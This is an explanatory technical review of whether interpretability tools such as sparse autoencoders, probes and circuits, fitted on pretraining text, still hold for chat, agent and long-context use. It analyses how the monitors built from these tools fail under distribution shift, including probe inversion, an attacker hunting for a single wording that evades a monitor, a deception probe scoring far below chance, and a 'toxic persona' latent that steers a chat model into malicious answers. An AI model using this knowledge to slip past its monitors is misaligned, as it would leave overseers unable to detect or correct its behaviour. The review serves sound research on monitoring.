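# Transfer of interpretability findings from pretraining text to chat, agentic and long-context deployment

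## Where interpretability results are fitted and where models are used

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. A typical finding about a language model is that a certain direction in its internal state represents refusing a request, or that a few components carry out a certain task. Researchers mostly obtain such findings from web pages or short test sentences, which are easy to get and similar to the text the model was first trained on. People then use the same models to hold conversations, operate software and read long documents. Whether a finding still holds in these uses has to be tested, and the answer matters to anyone who wants to monitor a deployed model.

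### Tokens, activations and the chat template

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revise it through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck between earlier and later layers, so even a small error in it can noticeably hurt the model's predictions. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers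 for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 36,000 residual-stream vectors.

Developers usually make a model in two stages. They first pretrain it on general text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then train it further to answer users in a fixed conversation format to get a chat model. The chat model has the same architecture as the base model but different weights (the learned numbers that determine what the network computes).

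A chat model still receives a single sequence of tokens. Software turns the conversation into that sequence with a chat template, which inserts reserved symbols called control tokens to mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's reply should start. Many templates also mark the developer's standing instructions, the model's calls to outside tools and the tools' outputs. Ordinary web pages hardly ever contain these symbols.

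### Dictionaries, probes and circuits

A single activation seems to carry many concepts at once, overlaid on the same few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every direction:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

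Here $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned weights and offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak or negative values to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one direction. A latent is one such direction together with its strength on each token. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

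$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra reconstruction error is acceptable for one fewer active latent. Earlier designs penalised the sum of the latents' strengths instead of their count. Top-K dictionaries drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest latents on each token. Those the Qwen Team released for Qwen3-8B have about 65,000 latents and keep 50 or 100 per token.

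This loss has no term for meaning, so researchers label the latents afterwards by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024), for example, gave GPT-4o the 20 strongest passages for each sampled latent and asked for a description. The choice of text therefore affects both the directions the dictionary learns and the labels people attach to them.

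A probe is a small classifier that detects a property of the input or output, such as a request for help with a crime, from the model's activations. The linear kind computes

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where $w$ is a learned direction and $b$ a learned offset. Training needs labelled examples of both classes, and it picks the $w$ and $b$ that give those examples the right labels with the highest probability. The probe will use whatever separates the two piles of examples, including accidents such as one pile having longer sentences.

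A circuit is a subset of a model's components (attention heads, MLP layers or dictionary latents) that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. To test the claim, they replace the activations of everything outside the subset with average values or values from a different prompt, and check whether the behaviour survives. They may also replace the activations of the subset itself and check that the behaviour disappears. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reproduces what the model computes on a stated set of inputs. For circuits, those inputs are usually short sentences built from one template, with slots for names or numbers.

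### Scores, and what they leave out

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls an L0 of 10 to 20 small, 30 to 60 medium and 90 to 150 big, and recommends the medium range for most purposes. L0 cannot exceed K in a strict Top-K dictionary, but it can rise on unfamiliar text in a dictionary that activates latents by threshold. Such a rise is one early sign that the inputs have changed.

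Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. Reports define it in two ways that give different numbers, so figures from two suites can't safely be compared without checking the formula. Lieberum and colleagues divide the squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation, and report the result as the fraction of variance *unexplained*. He, Shu and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 80 and individual activations scatter around it with a variance of 20, so that their mean squared length is 100. A dictionary with a squared error of 4 then explains 1 − 4/20 = 80% of the variance by the first convention and 1 − 4/100 = 96% by the second.

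Both conventions treat all parts of an activation alike, whether or not the model uses them. Loss recovered measures how well the dictionary's reconstruction preserves what the model uses to predict the next token. The evaluator runs the model on the same text three times and records its next-token prediction loss with the layer's activations unchanged ($L_{orig}$), deleted ($L_{del}$), and replaced by the reconstruction ($L_{rec}$).

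$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{del} - L_{rec}}{L_{del} - L_{orig}}$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 10.0 after deletion and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction then recovers (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0) = 95% of the increase caused by deletion. This figure is close to 100% only because deletion damages the model so much. The reconstruction still raises the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 11. Many reports therefore give the increase in loss over the original model, here 0.4, which they call delta loss.

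The two kinds of score can differ widely for the same dictionary. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of how safety behaviour and language identity overlap inside models, reports dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B that recover 98.3% of the loss on held-out samples of their own training mix but explain 77.6% of the variance. More than a fifth of the variance is therefore missing, with little effect on average next-token prediction. Neither figure is enough to determine whether the missing part matters for a rarer behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request.

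Probes are scored by their error rates and by AUROC. A probe outputs a number, so a user who wants a yes or no must choose a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the probe flags at that threshold, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

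A change of setting can make a classifier worse without lowering its AUROC. Suppose four harmless cases have raw scores ($w \cdot x + b$) of −4, −3, −2 and −1, four harmful ones have 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the threshold is 0. If a new prompt format adds 2.5 to every score, the ranking is unchanged and AUROC stays at 1, but two of the four harmless cases now lie above the threshold, so the false positive rate rises from 0 to 50%.

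### The text behind the public dictionaries

Training a good dictionary takes a lot of computing, so most researchers work with a few public suites. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary in Gemma Scope, which covers Google's Gemma 2 models, on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3. Two suites from 2026 cover Alibaba's Qwen3 family. One is Qwen-Scope, and the other, from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues), is for the chat models. The suites' own reports describe the training text as follows.

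| Suite | Language models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | Gemma 2 base models; three layers of the 9B chat model | Text like Gemma 1's pretraining data; for the chat model, the same documents with chat markers added |
| Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues) | Gemma 3, base and chat, 270M to 27B parameters | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data; for the chat models, further training on Gemma's replies to prompts from two public chat collections |
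| Llama Scope (He, Shu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B base | SlimPajama, a public pretraining corpus of web pages, code, books and papers |
| Qwen-Scope (Qwen Team) | Six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 base models, one chat model | Alibaba's in-house pretraining data |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (He, Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B to 8B | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages |

Only Gemma Scope 2 uses real replies by a chat model, and McDougall and colleagues still score their dictionaries on pretraining text unless they note otherwise. A dictionary "for a chat model" may have been trained without any chats. He, Wang and colleagues, for example, ran their chat models on educational web pages and held back a tenth of the same collection for scoring.

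The texts are also short. He, Shu and colleagues cut every training document to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words. The Gemma Scope report gives no sequence length for training, but Lieberum and colleagues computed their main scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. McDougall and colleagues did the same for Gemma Scope 2, and He, Wang and colleagues also scored at 1,024 tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later rescored several released suites on 128-token windows of Wikipedia text.

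Some dictionaries are also trained without certain tokens. According to that rescoring, both Gemma suites and Llama Scope leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The Qwen Team filtered out extremely large activations, which in two of its models appear mostly at the first token. When Lieberum and colleagues added chat markers to their documents, they excluded the opening user marker from training because its activations are much larger than the rest and identical in every document. These exclusions have sound numerical reasons, but they mean that the positions where a chat differs most visibly from a web page are among the least likely to be included in a dictionary's training.

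Deployment differs in all these respects. A chat alternates between a person and the model, often over many turns. An agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools, accumulates a transcript of its own messages, program output, error logs and fetched documents. Qwen3-8B accepts 128,000 tokens of context, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). That is about 125 times the length at which He, Wang and colleagues scored their dictionaries for the model, and some commercial models take prompts of a million tokens. Google DeepMind (2025) nevertheless named auditing and debugging AI agents among the intended uses of Gemma Scope 2, alongside work on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), hallucinations and sycophancy.

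Researchers already routinely apply interpretability tools fitted on pretraining text to other settings. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trains dictionaries on fixed-length chunks of a pretraining corpus and uses them to study step-by-step reasoning. He, Wang and colleagues looked for refusal latents in their web-text dictionaries by running a harmful request and a refusal through the chat model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* applies Gemma Scope's base-model dictionaries directly to the Gemma 2 9B chat model, citing earlier transfer tests as justification.

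In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a dictionary on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they hypothesised that the representations governing generalisation form during pretraining. They then applied it to the chat model, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Among 2.1 million latents they found one for a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the chat model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers. A latent learned from pretraining text can therefore causally affect a chat model's behaviour. The experiment does not estimate how many relevant latents the dictionary failed to learn, because it searched only those the dictionary had learned.

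### What can change between fitting and use

Researchers fit or score an explanation or monitor on inputs from a reference distribution. The inputs the model receives in use come from the deployment distribution, and a difference between the two is called distribution shift. In the literature, "transfer" covers at least six different changes, one in the model and five in the inputs. Success under one of them is weak evidence of success under the others.

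The weights may change while the text stays the same, as when researchers use a dictionary trained on a base model to reconstruct the activations of the chat model derived from it. Lieberum and colleagues tested this and found only a small additional increase in prediction loss.

The topic or language may change between fitting and use. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope on separate parts of the Pile, a public collection of mixed text. Delta loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a collection of multilingual parliamentary proceedings. They suspect that the Europarl result is due to the mostly English training text.

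A change of format puts the same content in a different wrapper, such as control tokens, a tool call or a block of structured data. The training data for Gemma Scope's chat-model dictionaries comes close to isolating this change, because it is ordinary pretraining text placed between chat markers.

Context length is a separate concern because attention lets each token draw on everything before it. In Gemma Scope, reconstruction error for the residual stream rises steeply over the first few tokens, then more and more slowly. He, Shu and colleagues ran their dictionaries over 166 long documents, each cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% above its level on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. The decline in quality was mild and levelled off by the end of the window, but 8,192 tokens is a small fraction of what current models accept.

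The author of the text may change between fitting and use. Text is on-policy if the model under study wrote it and off-policy otherwise. Pretraining documents are off-policy, but in a chat or an agent transcript the model has written much of what it reads. The replies that McDougall and colleagues collected from Gemma are on-policy. About a third of the data used to fit the Llama dictionaries in *When Safety Speaks a Language* is logs of people talking to many different chatbots, which are in chat format but largely off-policy.

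Finally, an attacker may choose inputs to defeat the monitor. Every score above is an average over inputs that nobody chose for that purpose. An attacker who can try many wordings needs only one that gets through, and a low average error rate does little to rule out that such a wording exists.

Real deployments combine these changes, and so do many experiments. He, Shu and colleagues point out that a claim of transfer to chat models involves the language model, the dictionary's training data and the downstream task, and that earlier studies differed in which of these they varied. Their own test ran chat logs through the chat model, so weights and text changed together. When such a test gives a bad result, it is hard to tell which change caused it, though a good result is reassuring for that combination. The following sections therefore group studies by what they vary: the weights alone, the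 text alone, the dataset or prompt template, the length of the conversation, and then several of these at once, as in production-like traffic, deliberate attacks and agent work.

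## Why a fit on one kind of text may hold or fail on another

Training minimizes the average error of a dictionary or probe over the reference distribution. How well that average predicts the error on other text depends first on how much the other text overlaps with the reference distribution.

### From reference error to deployment error

Write $\ell(x)$ for an explanation's error on an input $x$, such as a dictionary's squared reconstruction error. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of that input in the reference distribution and $q(x)$ its probability in deployment. Training makes the average of $\ell$ under $p$ small, but a user of the model needs the average under $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ connects the two:

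$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(x)] = \sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]$$

Statisticians call this importance weighting, and *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the squared-error version to Shimodaira (2000). The weight $q(x)/p(x)$ is an input's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the reference text. If no weight exceeds 10, the deployment error is at most 10 times the reference error. Where $p$ is close to zero and $q$ is not, the weight is very large, and the reference error gives no useful bound on the deployment error.

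Suppose a dictionary explains 80% of the variance in activations on 99.9% of the reference text and 20% on the remaining 0.1%, which consists of conversations. If activations vary equally in both parts, the dictionary explains 0.999 × 80 + 0.001 × 20 = 79.94% of the variance overall, barely below 80%. If the deployed model handles only conversations, the dictionary explains just 20% in deployment. Conversations are 1,000 times as common in deployment as in the reference text, so the unexplained variance in deployment can be at most 1,000 times the overall 20.06%. That limit is 20,060%, which is too high to rule out any possible result.

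Researchers could estimate the deployment error by properly weighting the conversations in their sample, if it contained enough of them. Lieberum and colleagues scored Gemma Scope on about 2.1 million tokens, and 0.1% of that is two sequences of 1,024 tokens. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2017) cites theoretical guarantees that hold only if the average squared weight is finite. That average is 1,000 in the example, and it grows without limit as conversations become rarer in the reference text. Much of the later work assumes that the weights have an upper limit or are known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), which instead estimates unbounded weights from samples. Neither assumption suits long conversations, because nobody knows how probable a given conversation is under either distribution.

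Reweighting cannot correct for inputs that are absent from the reference distribution. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) describes such gaps as typical of problems with high-dimensional inputs. A transcript full of control tokens has essentially no probability among ordinary web pages, so a score on web pages does not limit the error on such transcripts. Any claim of transfer needs a further assumption, for example that the new text produces activations similar to those the dictionary has learned to reconstruct.

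The formula also assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. For a dictionary, the correct answer is the activation, which depends on the text and the model's weights. Turning a base model into a chat model changes the weights, so the same text produces different activations. The formula then no longer bounds the dictionary's error, even if the training data covers the text perfectly.

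### Why dictionaries leave out rare concepts

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training tends to put them where they reduce the average loss most. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyse a simplified case in which each concept is either present or absent, concepts have perpendicular directions, and each latent serves one concept. Suppose concept $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and leaving it out adds a squared error of $\Delta_i$ each time. A latent for the concept removes that error but incurs the sparsity cost $\lambda$ whenever it is active, so it lowers the average loss by

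$$v_i = p_i\,(\Delta_i - \lambda)$$

Michaud and colleagues set $\Delta_i$ to 1 for every concept. Loss is then lowest when the latents go to the most frequent concepts, one latent each.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for a concept seen once in a thousand tokens is worth 0.0009, and one for a concept seen once in ten million tokens is worth 0.00000009, or 10,000 times less. The rarer concept gets a latent only after all the more common ones, unless leaving it out causes a much larger error per occurrence. Leaving it out also hardly changes the average score. However, both frequencies are for the reference text. A concept that is very rare on web pages may appear constantly in chats, as refusal does in an example below, under dictionaries trained on different text.

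Larger dictionaries capture rarer concepts, but coverage improves slowly with size. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic observed that their dictionaries had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops (cited in Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024, *Decoding Dark Matter*). They suggested that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens may take a billion latents. By the same rule of thumb, the Qwen3-8B dictionaries with about 65,000 latents capture concepts that occur about once in 65,000 tokens.

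*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports how often latents fire in three dictionaries. In the middle of the range, frequency falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank, so the thousandth most common latent fires about a tenth as often as the hundredth. Frequency falls faster among the rarest latents, but part of this may be an artefact, because the sample of 100,000 tokens was too small to measure latents that fire once in a million.

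Dictionaries learn rare concepts more slowly even when they have enough latents for every concept. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, show that the average training update for an isolated latent's direction is proportional to how often the latent is active. Under plain gradient descent, a once-in-ten-million concept therefore needs 10,000 times as many steps as a once-in-a-thousand concept to correct the same fraction of its error. Adam, an optimiser used for many dictionaries, narrows the gap, but in their idealised analysis the rarer concept still needs at least 100 times as many steps, the square root of the frequency ratio.

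Their alternative learning rule divides out the frequency. It makes the rates exactly equal only if the latents' estimated activations stay fixed and the expected activation statistics match the observed ones. In a synthetic test, the new method detected the rarest quarter of the concepts better than standard designs did. The test had as many latents as concepts (16,384 of each), so a shortage of latents can't explain the difference.

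Common concepts may also take up more than one latent. Some concepts vary along several dimensions, like positions on a circle, and a dictionary can keep lowering its loss by splitting such a concept among more and more latents. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one very common concept of this kind took up so many latents that a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts. They leave open whether real dictionaries do this. In toy data where points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss.

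Direct observations of missing latents agree with the basic account. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an image-model dictionary with no dedicated latent for purple underparts in birds, which very few training photographs showed. Muhamed and colleagues further trained a dictionary with 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B, either on general web text or on 13.9 million tokens of web text selected for its similarity to physics papers. The latents of the physics version covered many more of the rare tokens in physics papers. However, training on the right topic didn't ensure transfer to another format. Training for several passes over a tiny seed sample of papers improved results on papers but worsened them on physics questions written as instructions.

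### How a probe can invert

A dictionary that lacks a concept gives no signal for it, whereas a probe can give a strong signal in the wrong direction. Suppose a probe's score is

$$s = c + 2k$$

where $c$ is +1 if the concept of interest is present and −1 if it is absent, and $k$ is +1 or −1 for some accidental cue, such as a formal tone. The probe predicts "present" when $s$ is above 0. In the training data the cue always agrees with the concept, so positive cases score 3, negative cases score −3 and the probe makes no errors. If the cue reverses in deployment, positive cases score 1 − 2 = −1 and negative cases score −1 + 2 = 1, so every prediction is wrong.

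| Relation of cue to concept | Scores of positive cases | Scores of negative cases | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees, as in training | 3 | −3 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Unrelated | 3 or −1, equally often | −3 or 1, equally often | 50% | 0.75 |
| Always opposite | −1 | 1 | 0% | 0.00 |

When the cue is unrelated to the label, accuracy is at chance, although the probe still ranks cases fairly well. Accuracy falls below chance if the cue is the opposite of the label in more than half of deployment cases and agrees with it in the rest.

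More training data of the same kind would not help. Any score that puts positive weights on $c$ and $k$ separates the training cases perfectly, and the inputs that could distinguish these scores, those where cue and concept disagree, have $p(x) = 0$. Johansson and colleagues construct an example with points in a square, where the label depends on the vertical coordinate. In training, the two coordinates always have opposite signs, so either one is enough to predict the label, and the labelled data give no reason to prefer one over the other. In deployment, they always have the same sign, so a classifier that uses the vertical coordinate is always right and one that uses the horizontal coordinate is always wrong.

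Muhamed and colleagues studied a natural case of the same problem using Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly, and tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each job. They chose which gender-related latents to remove from the classifier's computation using labelled data in which gender did not determine profession. Developers won't have collected such data for a cue they don't suspect.

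The ambiguity is common because activations have many dimensions. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that many directions fit a training set with fewer examples than dimensions. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.12 for a deception probe on one kind of lie.

### Reasons to expect transfer

A fit may hold even when nothing guarantees that it will. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and often changes them only slightly, so the same text should produce similar activations before and after. Consistent with this, Lieberum and colleagues measured only a small extra prediction loss when they used base-model dictionaries on a chat model. But a change that is small overall can still be large along a few directions, and safety training is meant to change specific behaviours.

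A network with limited capacity also benefits from reusing concepts. Paris is the same city in an encyclopedia, a chat and a tool's output, so one direction can represent it in all three. Wang and colleagues learned a "toxic persona" latent from pretraining text and then used it to steer a chat model, which suggests that some reuse occurs. If activations are sums of reusable directions, the text used to fit a dictionary needs to include the individual concepts but not every combination of them. The dictionary could then reconstruct activations from a conversation that would never occur in that text.

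*An encoder is less certain to work well on new combinations of concepts.* Suppose the directions for two concepts A and B overlap, with a cosine of 0.5, and the encoder marks A as present whenever the activation's component along A's direction exceeds 0.8. On familiar text, B has strength 1 and contributes 0.5 to that component, which causes no error. On new text, B reaches strength 2 and contributes 1.0, so the encoder marks A as present when it is absent. For a simple statistical model of activations, Vafaii and colleagues prove more generally that if two directions overlap without being parallel, no encoder that computes a latent from a single weighted sum of the input can give, for every input, the exact probability that the concept is present. The best approximation depends on which concepts usually occur together in the reference text.

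*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) also showed how easily people can mistake a pattern in one dataset for a concept that applies across datasets. The researchers ran four collections of sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and read the ten sentences in each that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 of the last layer, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one Wikipedia collection described historical events with their dates, and those from novels described people pulling objects out of pockets and cases.

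For 25 randomly chosen neurons, annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, and in 14% of sets drawn at random. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Arbitrary directions in the activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a convincing set of top examples was not evidence that a direction had a special role in the model.

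Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions with a stable association. They divided sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron and word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one collection and almost none in four, so chance does not explain the 1.9%. The study examined neurons in an older kind of model rather than dictionary latents. But researchers still label latents from the passages that activate them most strongly, so a label based on one corpus is open to the same mistake.

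### Mechanisms and the inputs used to test them

Circuit research gives a stronger reason to expect transfer than probing does, because a circuit is a claim about what the network's components compute rather than a correlation found in a sample. The components have the same weights whatever the input. If two attention heads together find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it, they should do so in a web page, a chat or an error log. On this view, a correctly identified mechanism works the same way on any text where it runs, and a failure on new text means the mechanism was misidentified.

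Every test of a mechanism is made on some set of inputs. When researchers replace the activations of all components outside the mechanism and find the behaviour intact, they have shown that those components are unnecessary for the prompts they tried. A component that did nothing on those prompts may matter on others. A proof from the weights that covered every possible input would not have this limitation, but replacement experiments do not provide one.

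In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested simplified versions of small transformers on new inputs. They trained two-layer models to match brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. They then simplified the vectors that determine which positions the second attention layer attends to, keeping only the dimensions that varied most on training data. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

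The sample used to choose the dimensions could be part of the problem, and Friedman and colleagues expect that more varied data would sometimes help. They also suggest that a feature may account for little of the variation in activations and still be essential on harder inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two dimensions of its activations preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard one was at chance with fewer than four.

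Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that used no data. It restricted the attention layer to its highest-scoring token instead of spreading attention over several. The simplified model matched the original on unfamiliar bracket patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. The simplification therefore failed under one of the two shifts even though it wasn't fitted to a reference sample, and only the test on deeper nesting revealed the failure.

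In models trained on Java code, the simplifications were also less faithful on other programming languages. The gap was largest for "algorithmic" predictions such as repeating an earlier name. With one attention head that seemed to do this copying simplified, the model agreed with the original 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language, counting only cases the original got right. The original's copying mechanism evidently worked on the new languages, so a mechanism can generalize even when a researcher's description of it does not. The argument from mechanisms is therefore sound in principle but of limited use without tests on the new inputs.

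*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the question from new datasets to a single conversation, treating the accumulating context as a distribution shift. In Gemma 3, a direction that separated true from false answers kept working on general questions but reversed on questions about the conversation's own topic. The weights did not change, so the preceding text must have caused the reversal.

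## Same text, different weights: from base model to chat model

Researchers can isolate the effect of chat training by running the same text through a base model and its chat version and scoring the same dictionary or probe on each.

### Swapping dictionaries between models

The transfer test in Gemma Scope followed up a July 2024 experiment on three small open models: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first version of Gemma 2B. For each, the researchers trained one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, at the same middle layer and on the same text, the Pile. They then swapped the dictionaries and scored them on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile, without chat formatting. They left out a few tokens with extremely large activations. The table gives the results on the chat models.

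| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | L0 | Loss recovered | Delta loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 27 | 95.75% | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 18 | 97.64% | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat model | 60 | 99.40% | 0.06 | 79.1% |
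| Gemma v1 2B | Base model | 219 | 25.32% | 6.99 | −1,499% |

The two Mistral dictionaries look interchangeable on loss recovered, but the damage from deletion again inflates the score. Deletion raises the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, about the loss from guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A reconstruction that added 0.87 to the loss would therefore still score 90%, even though that is nearly nine times as much as the base dictionary adds.

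The difference is clearer in explained variance. The base dictionary leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained and the chat dictionary 30.8%, so using the base dictionary increases the error by about 27%. The base dictionary also activates 126 latents per token, compared with 101 for the chat dictionary. Extra latents normally reduce the error, so the gap would probably be wider at equal L0.

On Qwen, the base dictionary adds less to the loss than the chat model's own dictionary does, but it explains 17 percentage points less of the variance. A researcher who reported only the loss would conclude that the base dictionary was better.

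The base dictionary failed completely on Gemma. Its negative explained variance means its error was about 16 times that of always guessing the average activation. The researchers attributed the failure to the unusually large difference between this model's base and chat weights. Base dictionaries for the later Gemma 2 transfer much better, as described below, so the failure is not typical of Google's models.

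The excluded tokens made up less than 1% of the total in every model. In Mistral's chat model they made up about 0.2%, and nearly all were start-of-text markers and line breaks. Including them raised the base dictionary's mean squared error from 1,327 to about 724,000 and lowered its explained variance to 32.2%, while loss recovered was still 98.38%. Start markers and line breaks are common in conversations too, so the good scores in the table do not apply to every position in a chat.

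The researchers repaired Mistral's base dictionary by training it further on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens, whereas training the chat dictionary from scratch had taken 800 million. With all tokens included, the repaired dictionary explained 65.4% of the variance, compared with 69.4% for the chat dictionary, and used fewer latents per token. The text used for the repair again came from the Pile, so the repair adapted the dictionary to the chat model's weights but not to conversations. The researchers did not check whether the repaired latents were as interpretable as those of a new dictionary, and they did not try the repair on Gemma.

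A later project applied existing base dictionaries to a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned for mathematics and a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned to write Python. On Mistral, explained variance fell from 68% to 58%, but the loss added by the dictionary barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.16. On Gemma, the added loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21, and explained variance was again far below zero. The Python model was built on the Gemma chat model, where base dictionaries had already failed, so the Python training may not be the cause.

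The project also directly compared each model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. This check takes little compute and can be run before reusing a dictionary, but two models are too few to establish a cutoff. Individual latents followed the same pattern. Across tokens, a typical latent's strength in the fine-tuned Mistral had a correlation of 0.96 with its strength in the original. For Gemma the average was 0.39, but about a tenth of the sampled latents still had correlations above 0.8, so some latents can remain usable even when the dictionary as a whole fails.

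### Testing on the chat model's own replies

Chat models rarely process text from the Pile in deployment, so Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 replies with the Gemma 2 9B chat model, using prompts from the data Google had used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They ran the base-model and chat-model dictionaries on the same replies. The extra loss from using the base dictionaries was small, as noted earlier, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger.

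Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some chat-specific features with little influence on next-token prediction. A dictionary trained on the base model would miss the new features and explain less variance, but the next-token loss would hardly change. If that is right, a small increase in loss is weak evidence that the dictionary captures chat-specific behaviours such as refusal.

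The chat dictionaries in this comparison are also a fairly weak baseline, because they too were trained on pretraining documents. The result shows that changing the weights causes little loss when both dictionaries are trained on similar text.

Replacing activations with the base dictionary's reconstruction sometimes *lowered* the chat model's loss on users' prompts. Lieberum and colleagues explain that chat training teaches a model to write good replies and does not reward it for predicting what users type. A lower loss on user text is therefore not evidence that the reconstruction is faithful, which matters for any monitor that reads requests before the model answers them.

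In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of text and weights across more models. They used SlimPajama text to train dictionaries with 65,536 latents at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They scored every dictionary in three settings: the base model on SlimPajama, the base model on real chat logs, and the chat model on the same logs. Only the weights differ between the second and third settings.

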